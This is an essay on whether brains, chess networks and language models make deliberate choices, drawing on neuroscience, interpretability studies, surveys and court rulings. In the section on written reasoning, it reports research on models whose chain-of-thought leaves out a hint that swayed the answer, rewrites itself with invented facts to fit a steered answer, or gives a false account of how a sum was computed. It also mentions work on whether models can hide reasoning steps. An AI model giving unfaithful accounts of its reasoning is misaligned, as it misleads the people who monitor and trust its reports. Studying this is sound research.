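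Wei Liu and Nai Ding, at Zhejiang University, changed the instructions given to Centaur. In one test they replaced the task description with a request to choose option A. Anyone who understood the request would have chosen A every time, but Centaur often gave the answers that people had given to the original task. It had apparently learned to use other patterns in the records. For instance, a participant's earlier choices are a good guide to her later ones, and a predictor can use them without working out what she is trying to achieve.

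Suppose one of Spicer's participants has chosen the safer of two gambles in three rounds out of four. She compares the gambles afresh each time, but noise in her judgement tips her toward the riskier one about once in four rounds. Centaur could learn to give the safer gamble a probability of 0.75, and if it sampled from those probabilities, its choices would be as variable as hers. It could arrive at 0.75 by comparing the gambles, by recognising a kind of person, or by counting how often she has chosen the safer gamble so far. All three methods would give the same predictions for this pair, but their predictions would differ if the experimenter changed the prizes so that the safer gamble was clearly worse, since a predictor that only counted her earlier choices would still predict that she would take it.

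## Measurements inside brains and networks before a choice appears

Different processes can produce the same answer, so researchers have to look inside a system to learn how it arrived at one. A system that chooses deliberately represents more than one option before acting, as McCarthy's structural criterion requires, and those representations help produce the act. People and language models also explain their choices, but their explanations may not match the process that led to the act.

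### Reading activity and changing it

To decode a choice, researchers record a system's activity many times, note what the system did each time, and train a simple classifier, often called a probe, to predict the act from the activity. They then test the probe on new recordings. If it predicts better than chance, the activity contains information about the coming act.

A probe can predict a choice from information that the system doesn't use. For example, a chess program might write every move it considers to a log file that nothing reads. A probe could learn to predict the program's play from the log, but deleting the log wouldn't change its moves. To find out which information affects a choice, researchers have to alter part of the system's activity and see whether the choice changes. Suppose the program plays move B after scoring a reply that makes move A look bad. If researchers erase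 that score and the program then plays A, the score was a difference-making cause of its playing B.

Interventions can mislead too. *“Local determination”, even if we could find it* (Roskies and Nahmias, 2016) gives the example of a current strong enough to make the motor cortex move a person's finger onto a button, which nobody would call her decision to press it. A good experiment therefore makes a small, specific change and compares its effect with those of equally large changes elsewhere. This is easy in a network, which an engineer can stop, edit and rerun. Most experiments on people can only decode brain activity, because they record it from outside the skull without changing it.

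### The build-up before a movement

The best-known of these recordings come from the laboratory of Benjamin Libet, a physiologist in San Francisco. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) had students flex a wrist or fingers whenever they felt like it while a spot of light circled a screen every 2.56 seconds. After each movement, the students reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that precedes voluntary movements and becomes visible when researchers average the recordings from many movements.

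The students reported feeling the urge to move about 200 milliseconds before they moved. On average, the readiness potential began about 350 milliseconds before the urge in the series where they reported no planning, and about 800 milliseconds before it where they had planned some of the movements. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act before the person is aware of any decision. They had usable data from only five students, but other laboratories have found the same order of events.

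This raises the worry that conscious choices are by-products of brain activity and don't cause what people do. List (2022), in *Mechanical Choices*, treats this worry as separate from determinism, since it could be true whether or not the brain is deterministic. Roskies and Nahmias doubt that Libet measured the time of a decision. People can notice a decision only after making it, so the time they report will always be too late. And because Libet kept only the recordings that ended in a movement, he couldn't tell whether the same build-up occurs when nobody moves.

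In 2008 Chun Siong Soon, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues put people in a brain scanner and let them press a left or right button whenever they liked. A decoder predicted which button they would press up to seven seconds before they reported deciding. Correcting for the scanner's slow signal increased this to about ten seconds. The Max Planck Society's *Unconscious decisions in the brain* presented this as a challenge to the assumption that the conscious mind makes our decisions.

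The decoder was right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Roskies and Nahmias call it "ludicrous" to read this as evidence that the earlier activity determined the choice. Someone who has pressed left three times in a row may be inclined to press right next, and her brain keeps a record of what she pressed. A decoder that picked up this record would do slightly better than chance without detecting any decision. Haynes himself said in a press release on the science news service idw that researchers still had to investigate whether a person could reverse a decision that these brain areas had prepared.

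### Noise that looks like preparation

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, offered a different account of the readiness potential. In their model, a quantity *x* stands for how close the brain is to moving. In each short interval Δt it changes by

(*I* − *kx*)Δt + noise,

where *I* is a weak constant push that comes from having agreed to move at some point, and *k* is a leak that pulls *x* back down. The person moves when *x* reaches a threshold. Without noise, *x* would settle at *I*/*k*, just below the threshold, and nothing would happen. With noise, it drifts up and down until a chance fluctuation takes it over.

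The smooth build-up then results from the averaging. If we averaged the height of the water in the seconds before each of the occasional waves that come over a harbour wall, we would get a gentle rise to the top of the wall. The start of that rise would not show that the wave had become inevitable, because the water had often risen as far and fallen back. Libet's method likewise selected the moments that ended in a movement.

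Schurger and colleagues set the model's parameters from how long people waited before moving. With the same parameters, the model closely reproduced the shape of the readiness potential. They also tested a new prediction by playing clicks at random moments that told participants to press the button at once. If *x* fluctuates all the time, the fastest presses should come when it is already high. When presses were fast, the voltage was indeed more negative in the half second before the click, as in a readiness potential, although participants could not have known when the click was coming.

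If this is right, Libet's students had decided that they would move at some point, and noise determined when, much as a random number determines whether a language model writes "train" or "bus". In the brain, though, the noise acts throughout the process, not only at the end.

The noise account has rivals, and *Probing for intentions*, a 2025 study, still describes what the readiness potential reflects as contested. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) found that brain activity becomes more similar from trial to trial as people approach a self-initiated action, more so than before an instructed one. The accumulator model can reproduce this only if the noise itself shrinks before the action, which looks more like some form of preparation.

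### Choices with something at stake

People have no reason to flex a wrist at one moment rather than another, so these experiments may reveal little about the choices for which people hold one another responsible. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, showed 18 people pairs of charities. In some blocks of trials, participants pressed a key to indicate which charity should receive $1,000. In others, both charities would receive $500 whichever key the participant pressed, so the choice was arbitrary. The screen and keys were the same in both kinds of block.

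| | Donation decided by the press | Press made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to respond | 2.3 seconds | 1.0 second |
| Agreement with the participant's earlier ratings | 91% | 52% |
| Participants with a significant build-up in the last second | 5 of 18 | 14 of 18 |

The average readiness potential was clear before arbitrary presses but did not differ significantly from zero before the donations. The noise account predicts this, because when a person values one charity more than another, that difference largely determines her choice and chance fluctuations have little effect. In the original analysis, the evidence that the signal was absent and not just small was inconclusive. It became moderate when the researchers measured the voltage against a baseline closer to the movement. Even if the signal was absent, other unconscious activity could have led to the donations, so the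 result doesn't show that conscious thought did. But it does show that we can't assume the same brain activity precedes both a wrist movement and a decision about money.

None of these recordings captures two options in the brain at once. The best evidence of that comes from monkeys with electrodes in their brains. Erin Rich and Joni Wallis reported in 2016 that while monkeys chose between two pictures representing different rewards, activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, alternated between patterns for the value of each. The switching predicted whether the animal would decide quickly or hesitate. McCarthy had asked for much the same thing in his imagined test on frogs. In 2020 Sébastien Ballesta and colleagues reported that electrically stimulating this region while monkeys chose between juices shifted their choices. Human brains are probably similar, but experimenters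 can rarely test this directly.

### Future moves inside a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the neural network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero with the engine's separate search program switched off. The network goes straight from a chess position to a move. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can look for information about a future move in the activations for the square where that move would end.

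In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate on h4. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move that follows. The researchers used activation patching to test whether the network relied on that later move. They ran the network on the real position and on a copy with one small change that spoiled the winning idea, such as an added piece. They then copied the activations for a single square from the altered run into the run on the real position.

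Across 22,500 hard puzzles that the network had solved, patching the square of the player's *next* move (h4 in the example) in one of the middle layers lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the destination of the first move, had an average effect of only 0.55. A probe could also read the player's next move from the network with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a copy with random weights. From the probe result alone, the network could be storing this information without using it, but the patching rules this out.

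Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several lines, as McCarthy's criterion requires. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, took 609 positions in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half. Disturbing the square of the follow-up to one move often made the network more likely to play the other. A system that weighs where each move leads should behave this way, because damaging one move's continuation makes the other look better. However, the effects varied considerably with the type of position, and Cruz does not claim to have distinguished planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

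A network can also compute the right move and not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the same network would have made if it had stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer ranked the winning move first but the final output was a different move. Patching showed that look-ahead was working in these positions too. Most of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Yet a separate output that estimates the chance of winning rated the winning move higher in 97% of cases.

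Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the look-ahead. When they shifted the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. In a general set of puzzles, the same shift led the network to solve 519 more but fail 129 that it had previously solved, so the preference for safety is often useful. The actor in McCarthy's formula does whatever the comparison returns, but in this network the comparison is one influence among several. A researcher who had found only the look-ahead would have predicted the wrong move thousands of times. A human player may likewise see a winning sacrifice and be too afraid to play it, although nobody has traced that inside a brain.

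### Rhymes chosen before the line is written

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looked for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, although the sampling procedure doesn't require a language model to plan ahead. They broke the model's activity into "features", patterns that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts, and had the model complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model's second line ended in "rabbit".

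Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that point, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", which doesn't rhyme. In a sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the inserted word about 70% of the time. The words in the middle of the line changed as well, so the model was composing the line to fit its ending.

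This is good evidence that a language model can hold more than one option in advance and that these options affect what it writes, but weaker evidence that it compares them. The "habit" result would be the same if the two words simply competed and the more active one won, without anything in the network assessing which would make the better line. Lindsey and colleagues also say their methods gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so nobody knows how common such planning is.

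### Answers that are there before the reasoning

*Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (2026), by Kyle Cox and colleagues, tested the natural assumption that a model's written reasoning leads to its answer. It trained probes to predict the answer from the model's activations at the last token before the reasoning began. Given one question that the model would eventually answer "yes" and another that it would answer "no", the probes could tell which was which about nine times in ten on most tasks, where guessing would be right half the time.

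Cox and colleagues then pushed the activations in the direction that the probe associated with the opposite answer. The final answer flipped in more than half of the cases, far more often than after pushes in unrelated directions. When this produced a wrong answer, the written reasoning changed to match it, sometimes by including invented facts and sometimes by drawing a conclusion that didn't follow from correct ones.

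This looks like Libet's finding in a machine, since the explanation comes after the answer is settled. The evidence is much stronger, because the probe was far more accurate than Soon's decoder, and when the experimenters changed the early state, the answer changed too. But an early leaning is not always a final decision. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) studied two large reasoning models as they worked and found that on easy factual questions, a probe could detect the final answer long before it appeared in the text. On difficult science questions, the answer emerged during the reasoning. A person asked for the capital of France doesn't deliberate either, and her answer would be just as settled if she had to write a paragraph first.

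A model's written reasoning becomes part of its later input, so it can affect the answer even if the model was already leaning one way. If conscious deciding were only a by-product, as some have concluded from Libet's experiments, it would have no such effect on the movement.

A model's written reasoning can influence its answer and still omit another important influence. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. In cases where the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

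A model can follow a hint without mentioning it in writing. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that when a task is hard enough that a model can reach an answer only by working through the steps in writing, those steps have to appear in the text. They found that models struggled to hide them. Written reasoning therefore seems more faithful the more a model relies on it to reach an answer. If an AI agent compares three buses in writing before booking one, researchers could test whether it relies on the comparison by editing it, for example by changing an arrival time, and seeing whether the booking changes.

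### Explaining a choice that somebody else switched

People's explanations can also fail to match what they did. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues described an experiment in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). An experimenter showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women. Participants pointed to the woman they found more attractive in each pair, and the experimenter handed them that photograph and asked for their reasons. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

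Participants noticed the switch at the time in about 13% of these trials. Even counting everyone who later claimed to have suspected something, no more than about a quarter of the switches were detected. In the other trials, participants explained a choice they had not made, sometimes citing a smile or earrings that only the rejected woman had. These explanations were about as detailed and confident as the ones for real choices. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

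The experiment shows that people can construct a fluent and sincere explanation from the photograph in their hand, so such an explanation is poor evidence of how they made the choice. The participants may still have had reasons when they pointed, since they could have compared the faces carefully and then lost track of the result.

Lindsey and colleagues found something similar when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimated the rough total, another determined that the last digit was 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described adding the units and carrying the one, the method taught in schools. It had learned to explain arithmetic from text that people wrote, but had developed a different way of doing it during training. The participants' reasons may have a similar source, since people know what others usually say about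 an attractive face.

Lindsey later ran what amounts to a choice-blindness test on Claude in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He wrote the model's reply for it, using an unrelated word such as "bread" in answer to a sentence about a crooked painting, and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said the word was an accident. In another version, he first inserted the pattern of activity for "bread" into the network at a point before the reply, as if the model had already been thinking of bread. The model then tended to accept the word as its own, and sometimes made up a reason for it.

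The visible conversation was the same in both versions, so the model's answer can't have depended only on the text. It depended partly on whether the word matched the activity before it. It took an intervention to find this connection between a report and an internal state, which is real but narrow. When Lindsey inserted concepts and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named them only about 20% of the time, even at the most favourable setting.

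These results don't show that Claude knows its own choices better than people do, because "bread" was an absurd reply, whereas Johansson's participants got a face that they might reasonably have picked. People would also object to an absurd substitute. A fairer test would replace the model's "train" with "bus", which was nearly as likely, and ask it to explain the decision. A language model can also consult its activations for earlier tokens, which normally remain stored, unchanged, while it answers the question about its reply. A participant's brain activity has changed by the time the experimenter asks, so she has only her memory of the face and the photograph in her hand.

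## Surveys and vignette studies of whom people credit with choice

Researchers have also asked the public whom they credit with choice. The answers are evidence of how people use the word and which details about an agent sway them, but they can't settle whether an agent really chooses. Everyone in a park might say that a radio-controlled toy dog decided to chase a ball, and they would all be wrong. Still, philosophers often base arguments on claims about what people ordinarily mean by free choice, and surveys can test those claims.

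### Asking the question directly

Astobiza (2023), in *Do people believe that machines have minds and free will?*, surveyed 25 people in Spain. They read that driving is unpredictable and that John was sitting in his autonomous vehicle without touching the steering wheel, then answered yes or no to "Did the autonomous vehicle act freely?" In the human version, John was touching the wheel, and the question was whether he had acted freely. Participants credited John with freedom significantly more often than they did the car, and Astobiza concludes that the public doesn't attribute free will to artificial systems.

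He gives no percentages, and in a sample of 25, a share near one half could easily be off by 20 points either way. The wording is a bigger problem, because neither version describes anything that John or the car did. Someone who answered "no" about the car might have thought that cars can't choose, that this one had to obey the traffic laws, or that it hadn't done anything yet.

Other surveys have asked about related qualities. According to the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024), two-thirds of respondents thought tools like ChatGPT have some degree of consciousness. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) compares how people see the minds and morals of 26 entities, including 14 AI systems, and reports that people attributed surprisingly high moral agency to some of these systems. Moral agency is closer to choice than consciousness is. A person could consider ChatGPT slightly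 conscious without having a view on whether it chooses.

Even a well-worded question about choice could get different answers from the same person, depending on whether it asks about making a choice or having one. *Criminal Responsibility and Neuroscience* describes experiments in which Shepard and O'Grady found that "making a choice" and "having a choice" express different concepts. A driver who carefully decides to take the ferry instead of the bridge, unaware that the bridge has closed, makes a choice but arguably doesn't have one. Someone could likewise say, without contradicting herself, that a chess program made a choice but didn't have one.

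### What people look for in a chooser

Andrew Monroe, Kyle Dillon and Bertram Malle varied the agent to find out which of its capacities people care about. Each of 197 online volunteers read about one of five characters: an ordinary human, an "akratic" human whose thoughts couldn't control his actions, a cyborg with a human brain in a mechanical body, an artificial intelligence in a human body, or an advanced robot (Brown University, 2014). The character broke seven rules of varying seriousness. Volunteers rated how much blame it deserved for each violation, then answered questions about its capacities and whether it had a soul.

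A second experiment, with 124 new volunteers, used the four characters in the table, which gives the typical view of each.

| Character | Soul | Able to choose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human | yes | yes | high |
| Akratic human | yes | no | low |
| Cyborg with a human brain | no | yes | high |
| Robot | no | no | low |

Although 68% of the second group believed in souls, whether a character had a soul barely affected whether volunteers credited it with free will, and didn't affect blame at all. The best predictors were whether the character could choose intentionally and whether it was free from other people's control. Malle's group therefore thinks people could credit a robot with free will if they came to believe it had these capacities. *Ordinary People Think Free Will Is a Lack of Constraint* (Vonasch, Baumeister and Mele, 2019) reached a similar conclusion from five experiments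 with 1,596 people. Telling people that someone lacked a soul did make them credit that person with less free will, but only to the extent that it made them doubt the person could make conscious decisions.

Many people use "can choose" and "has free will" interchangeably, so it is less impressive that the first predicts the second. The order of the questions matters too. Volunteers who had just blamed a character might have felt they ought to say it could have chosen otherwise, and other experimenters have found that people rate those who act immorally as freer than those who act well. The comparison between characters is stronger evidence. Volunteers denied free will to a human being and granted it to a cyborg with a metal body, so they weren't simply sorting people from machines. But the cyborg had a human brain, so we can't infer from this result whether they would have granted free will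 to one with a silicon brain that worked equally well.

Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) report that people's view of a particular wrongdoer's capacity to choose influences how they judge that person, but their general belief in free will has little or no influence. For example, someone who accepts Sam Harris's argument that free will is an illusion may still be angry with the man who stole her bicycle.

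### Robots that feel

Many people may doubt that robots choose because they doubt that robots feel anything. Joshua Shepherd tested this in *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility* (2015). His participants imagined humanoid machines that nobody could tell from people without an X-ray. Some participants read that the machines felt pain, had emotions, saw colours and consciously deliberated about what to do, while others read that they did none of these things. One of the machines, Sal, found a wallet and either stole or returned it. Participants tended to judge Sal free and responsible if the machines were described as conscious, but not otherwise.

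Shepherd's description of Sal combined consciousness and deliberation, which philosophers separate. A participant who read that Sal didn't consciously deliberate had practically been told that Sal didn't choose deliberately. Leaving out that phrase wouldn't remove the ambiguity entirely. In *Supplemental Materials for “Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will”*, Sytsma and Snater list "deliberate; intentional" among the dictionary definitions of "conscious", so some participants may have taken "not conscious" to mean "not on purpose".

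In *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, Nahmias, Allen and Loveall adapted Shepherd's robots for two experiments with students in Georgia. In one, 324 students read about either robots or humans doing the same things, such as freeing a dog's paw from a grate or hesitating between two cereals. They rated statements about free will, emotion and reasoning from 1 to 7. The robots' free-will ratings averaged near the middle of the scale, about one and a half standard deviations below the humans'.

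Some of these students read that the robots learned from experience, and others read that programmers had supplied all the information the robots needed. This made no detectable difference to any rating. If people denied choice to robots because programmers had settled everything beforehand, the robots that learned should have received higher ratings. Nahmias and colleagues suggest that students may think of every robot as fully programmed, whatever a vignette says. The vignette also didn't say that the program fixed each action, so the study didn't test determinism.

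In the other experiment, 278 students read either that the robots actually felt pain, saw colours and had emotions, or that they only appeared to. Students rated the conscious robots 0.31 of a point higher on free will. The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation and only just statistically significant. Ratings of moral responsibility did not differ significantly.

To find out why consciousness raised the free-will ratings, Nahmias and colleagues measured how much the description changed each of the students' other ratings, and how strongly each was associated with the free-will ratings when the rest were held constant. Multiplying the two figures gives that rating's share of the effect.

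| Rating | Increase when robots were conscious | Free-will points per point of this rating | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt, pride and similar emotions | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Basic emotions, such as fear | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Sensations, such as smells | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 0.30, almost the whole effect, and the link between sensations and free will was not significant. Nahmias and colleagues propose that people think an agent is free only if something can matter to it, which requires the capacity to feel satisfaction or regret about what it does. This is close to the thought that most machines have nothing at stake. But students who readily attribute guilt to robots may also readily attribute free will to them, without one judgement leading to the other. There is also some evidence of influence in the opposite direction, since other experimenters have changed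 people's willingness to call an agent conscious by changing whether its behaviour had deterministic causes. A better test would describe some robots that feel guilt but cannot smell, and others for which the reverse is true.

The vignette stated outright that some robots had conscious experiences and others didn't, yet the students' ratings of sensation in the table differed by only 0.91 points on a seven-point scale. Many of them apparently didn't accept what they had been told. The true influence of consciousness on judgements of free will could therefore be larger than 0.31, because the students being compared differed only slightly in how much they believed the robots had feelings.

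### Saying that a robot knew, and believing it

People readily use the language of choice for things they know can't choose. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed participants a film of two triangles and a circle moving, and all but one described it as a story, with one shape chasing or helping another. Participants could say this without believing that triangles have plans, so we need some way to tell whether a person who says that a robot "decided" means it literally.

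In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 Americans a story about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracted company, or a robot with artificial intelligence, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. Either a dry season led to serious illness, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was harmed. Each participant read one of the twelve versions and rated how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and wanted it.

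Participants judged the action equally wrong whether Jarvis was a robot, an employee or a company. Jarvis's knowledge of the pollution had a large effect on blame. The kind of agent had a small effect, and the robot usually received somewhat less blame than the employee or the company. Participants attributed similar knowledge to all three and didn't think any of them wanted to pollute the water.

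Participants then rated four statements: that Jarvis knew, that Jarvis "knew" (in quotation marks), that Jarvis had information, and that Jarvis was aware. If they had been speaking loosely, they should have preferred "knew" in quotation marks or "had information" for the robot. They didn't, and Stuart and Kneer infer that people really do attribute knowledge to robots.

But the story said that Jarvis knew, so participants who agreed may only have been repeating what they had read. The story also described the robot as one "which can make its own decisions", which a sceptic about machine choice would dispute. Participants probably paid little attention to the quotation marks, which were meant to signal that "knew" was only a manner of speaking. They accepted that the human employee "knew" about as readily as that he knew, although nobody would describe a person's knowledge as only a manner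 of speaking.

Another study that Stuart and Kneer describe more clearly separates what people say about robots from what they believe. Banks gave people standard tests of whether they attribute mental states to others, and found that they attributed them equally to robots and humans that behaved alike. But when she asked them directly whether the robot had a mind, about 60% said no. People can evidently make sense of a robot by attributing beliefs and goals to it, as Dennett recommends in his account of the intentional stance, and still deny on reflection that it has any.

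Stuart and Kneer also found that participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. When the robot knew of the risk and people fell ill, participants were less inclined to say that the robot had known than to say that the employee had. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once there are victims, people want a human who can answer for the harm. If so, people attribute knowledge and blame to a robot more freely when nobody has been harmed. The evidence is weak, though, since each version had only about 43 participants and, when the robot knew of the risk, the difference in blame only just reached significance.

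### People in a determined world

Most people believe that robots run on programs, but few believe that their own choices are determined. To compare judgments about robots and humans fairly, we need to know what people say about humans whose choices are determined. In 2007 Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe described a universe in which everything, including every decision, is completely caused by what happened before it. When asked, 86% of participants said that no one there could be fully morally responsible. Another group read about a man in that universe who kills his wife and children to be with his secretary, and 72% held him fully responsible. In a 2006 study by Eddy Nahmias and colleagues, participants read about a supercomputer that predicted a bank robbery from the laws of nature and the state of the world before the robber's birth, and 76% said he robbed the bank of his own free will.

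The answers therefore depend heavily on whether the question is abstract or about a particular person. They can also depend on the act's outcome. In experiments where only one action was possible, people were more willing to say the agent had chosen it when the outcome was good than when it was bad or neutral.

Participants also often misunderstand determinism. Dylan Murray and Nahmias argue that many who deny free will in a determined universe think that people's beliefs and desires there make no difference to what they do. This is closer to fatalism than to determinism. Other experimenters have found the opposite mistake among participants who affirm free will. After reading that only one outcome could follow from the past, these participants still think that the agent might have done something else. Both mistakes could affect judgements about machines. Someone who hears that a program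 determines a chess computer's move may conclude that comparing moves makes no difference to which one it plays, even though the program determines the move by making that comparison.

In a further series of experiments, people's views on whether a behaviour could occur in a determined universe depended on whether it seemed active or passive, not on whether it involved reasoning or was uniquely human. This could help explain why people readily say that a computer calculates but hesitate to say that it chooses, though the experiments concerned human behaviour.

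Philosophers are less likely to misread a description of determinism. List takes his figure of almost 60% compatibilists from the PhilPapers Survey. In its 2020 edition, about 19% favoured libertarianism, the view that people have free will and determinism is false, and about 11% thought there is no free will. The question was about free will in general, so these figures don't measure how many philosophers think machines can choose. A compatibilist may still think a chess program can't choose because it has no feelings or no goals of its own.

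### Whether machines face a stricter standard

People who rate a robot's freedom below a human's may hold the robot to a stricter standard, or they may apply the same standard to both and doubt that the robot meets it. Most of the evidence favours the second explanation. Voiklis and colleagues, whom Stuart and Kneer cite, found that people justified blaming robots and humans in the same terms, by referring to the agent's thoughts, intentions and capacity to choose. The students in Georgia rated the robots lower on reasoning and emotion as well as on free will, so they may have judged the robots less free because they thought them less able to reason and feel.

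Those students did require stronger evidence from the robots, since the same behaviour convinced them less. This need not be prejudice, because each student knows from her own case that a human who yells when a car door shuts on her hand is in pain, and she has no such knowledge of robots. Identical behaviour can also come from different processes, as with the two tic-tac-toe programs, which made the same moves although only one of them compared moves. The students' higher standard would be unfair only if people still denied choice to a robot after accepting that it had everything they require of a person.

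People may hold machines to different moral rules, which is a separate matter. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* reviews experiments in which an agent can sacrifice one person to save four. Malle, Voiklis and their colleagues found that people considered the sacrifice more permissible for a robot than for a human, and blamed the robot almost as much for doing nothing as for acting. Komatsu and colleagues found no such difference. In *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022) try to explain earlier findings that people judge machines by results and humans by intentions, using how much agency and experience people perceive in each.

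Studies comparing how much people blame humans and AI have had mixed results. In studies that Stuart and Kneer review, people blamed an AI driver more than a human driver for the same accident, and blamed a human and an AI equally for racist parole decisions. In cases based on real events, such as a chatbot that posted hate speech, they usually found the AI less at fault than a human. Blame is a poor measure of whether people think a machine chose, because it also depends on who else was involved. A participant may think the fertiliser robot and the employee made the same decision, but blame the robot less because she holds the farming company responsible for using it.

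## Cases and laws in which a machine's act had to be assigned to someone

A court has to find for one side, whereas a survey participant can blame the robot, the company or nobody. When a computer produced the act in dispute, judges have sometimes had to say whether there was a decision and, if so, whose it was. They were applying tax, data protection and contract law, not answering a philosophical question, but their reasons are still useful because they had to say what a decision requires.

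### A letter that nobody had read

In 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian tax office about $1.16 million, including about $335,000 in interest for late payment. He asked the office to cancel the interest. The officer handling his request typed some details into a template, and a computer produced a letter in which the office agreed to accept $839,115.43, interest included, by the end of January. The officer had not read the letter or meant to cancel anything. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later cancelled only a very small part of the interest. He argued that it had no power to do this because it had already decided the matter in the letter.

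In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges ruled against Pintarich. They agreed with him that the letter, read naturally, meant his payment would clear the whole debt. But they held that a decision to cancel interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it, and that nobody had reached a conclusion. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that the first judge to hear the case had also looked for deliberation, assessment or analysis by the officer and found no evidence of it. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such mix-ups were unlikely to happen very often.

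Justice Kerr, who dissented, was sceptical about that. Australian departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and under a 2011 statute on business names, a computer program's decision could stand as the agency's own. He wrote that the legal conception of a decision "cannot be static". He would have asked whether the act fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take it for a decision. He compared the officer to someone who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error, and signs it without checking. An agency could not disown that letter just because its officer had meant something else.

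The majority's first requirement, a mental process, is close to deliberate choice. The officer had made no such choice about the interest, and neither had the computer, which only put his figures into a standard letter. The judges therefore didn't have to decide whether a program that weighed Pintarich's reasons could have supplied the mental process. If only a human process counts, a fully automated refusal isn't a decision either, and the person refused may have nothing to challenge unless a statute provides otherwise. The majority acknowledged that their account of a decision might not suit every legal issue.

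In October 2018, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal. A commentator for The Tax Institute (2018) found the question of whether there had been a decision interesting but of no practical help in running a modern tax system.

### A score that counted as a decision

In Germany, a lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in court papers, after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA scores people on how likely they are to repay, based on how others with similar characteristics have behaved. When OQ asked about her score, the agency described its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

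Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed if a contract requires them, if national law authorizes them with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. The Court of Justice of the European Union had to determine whether SCHUFA had made a decision about OQ. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case was the Court's first chance to interpret the article.

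The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) held that computing a credit score is itself a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The CJEU also worried that people would be less protected if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA, the credit agency, would not have to explain its reasoning to OQ, the loan applicant, and the bank couldn't, because it generally doesn't know how the agency arrives at a score.

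The finding about banks resembles half of List's test for difference-making causes. Given a low score, nearly any clerk on any day would have turned OQ down. But even a thermostat passes that test, and the Court didn't ask whether SCHUFA's program had represented lending and refusing as alternatives. Nothing in the judgment suggests that it had, since the program's task was to estimate how likely she was to repay. A score can therefore be a decision in EU law without being a deliberate choice by the program that computed it. This fits the wording of Article 22, under which a decision "based on" automated processing need not be made by a machine.

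The Australian court found that a letter that looked like a decision to Pintarich and his bank was not one, because nobody had reached the conclusion it expressed. The EU court found that a score SCHUFA regarded as mere information was a decision, because of what usually followed from it. The Australian court had to determine whether an official had already used a legal power, while the European one had to determine who owed OQ an explanation. Neither result depended on whether the computer could compare options. The broader meaning of "decision" was worse for SCHUFA, because it made the company responsible for more.

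### The programmer's knowledge

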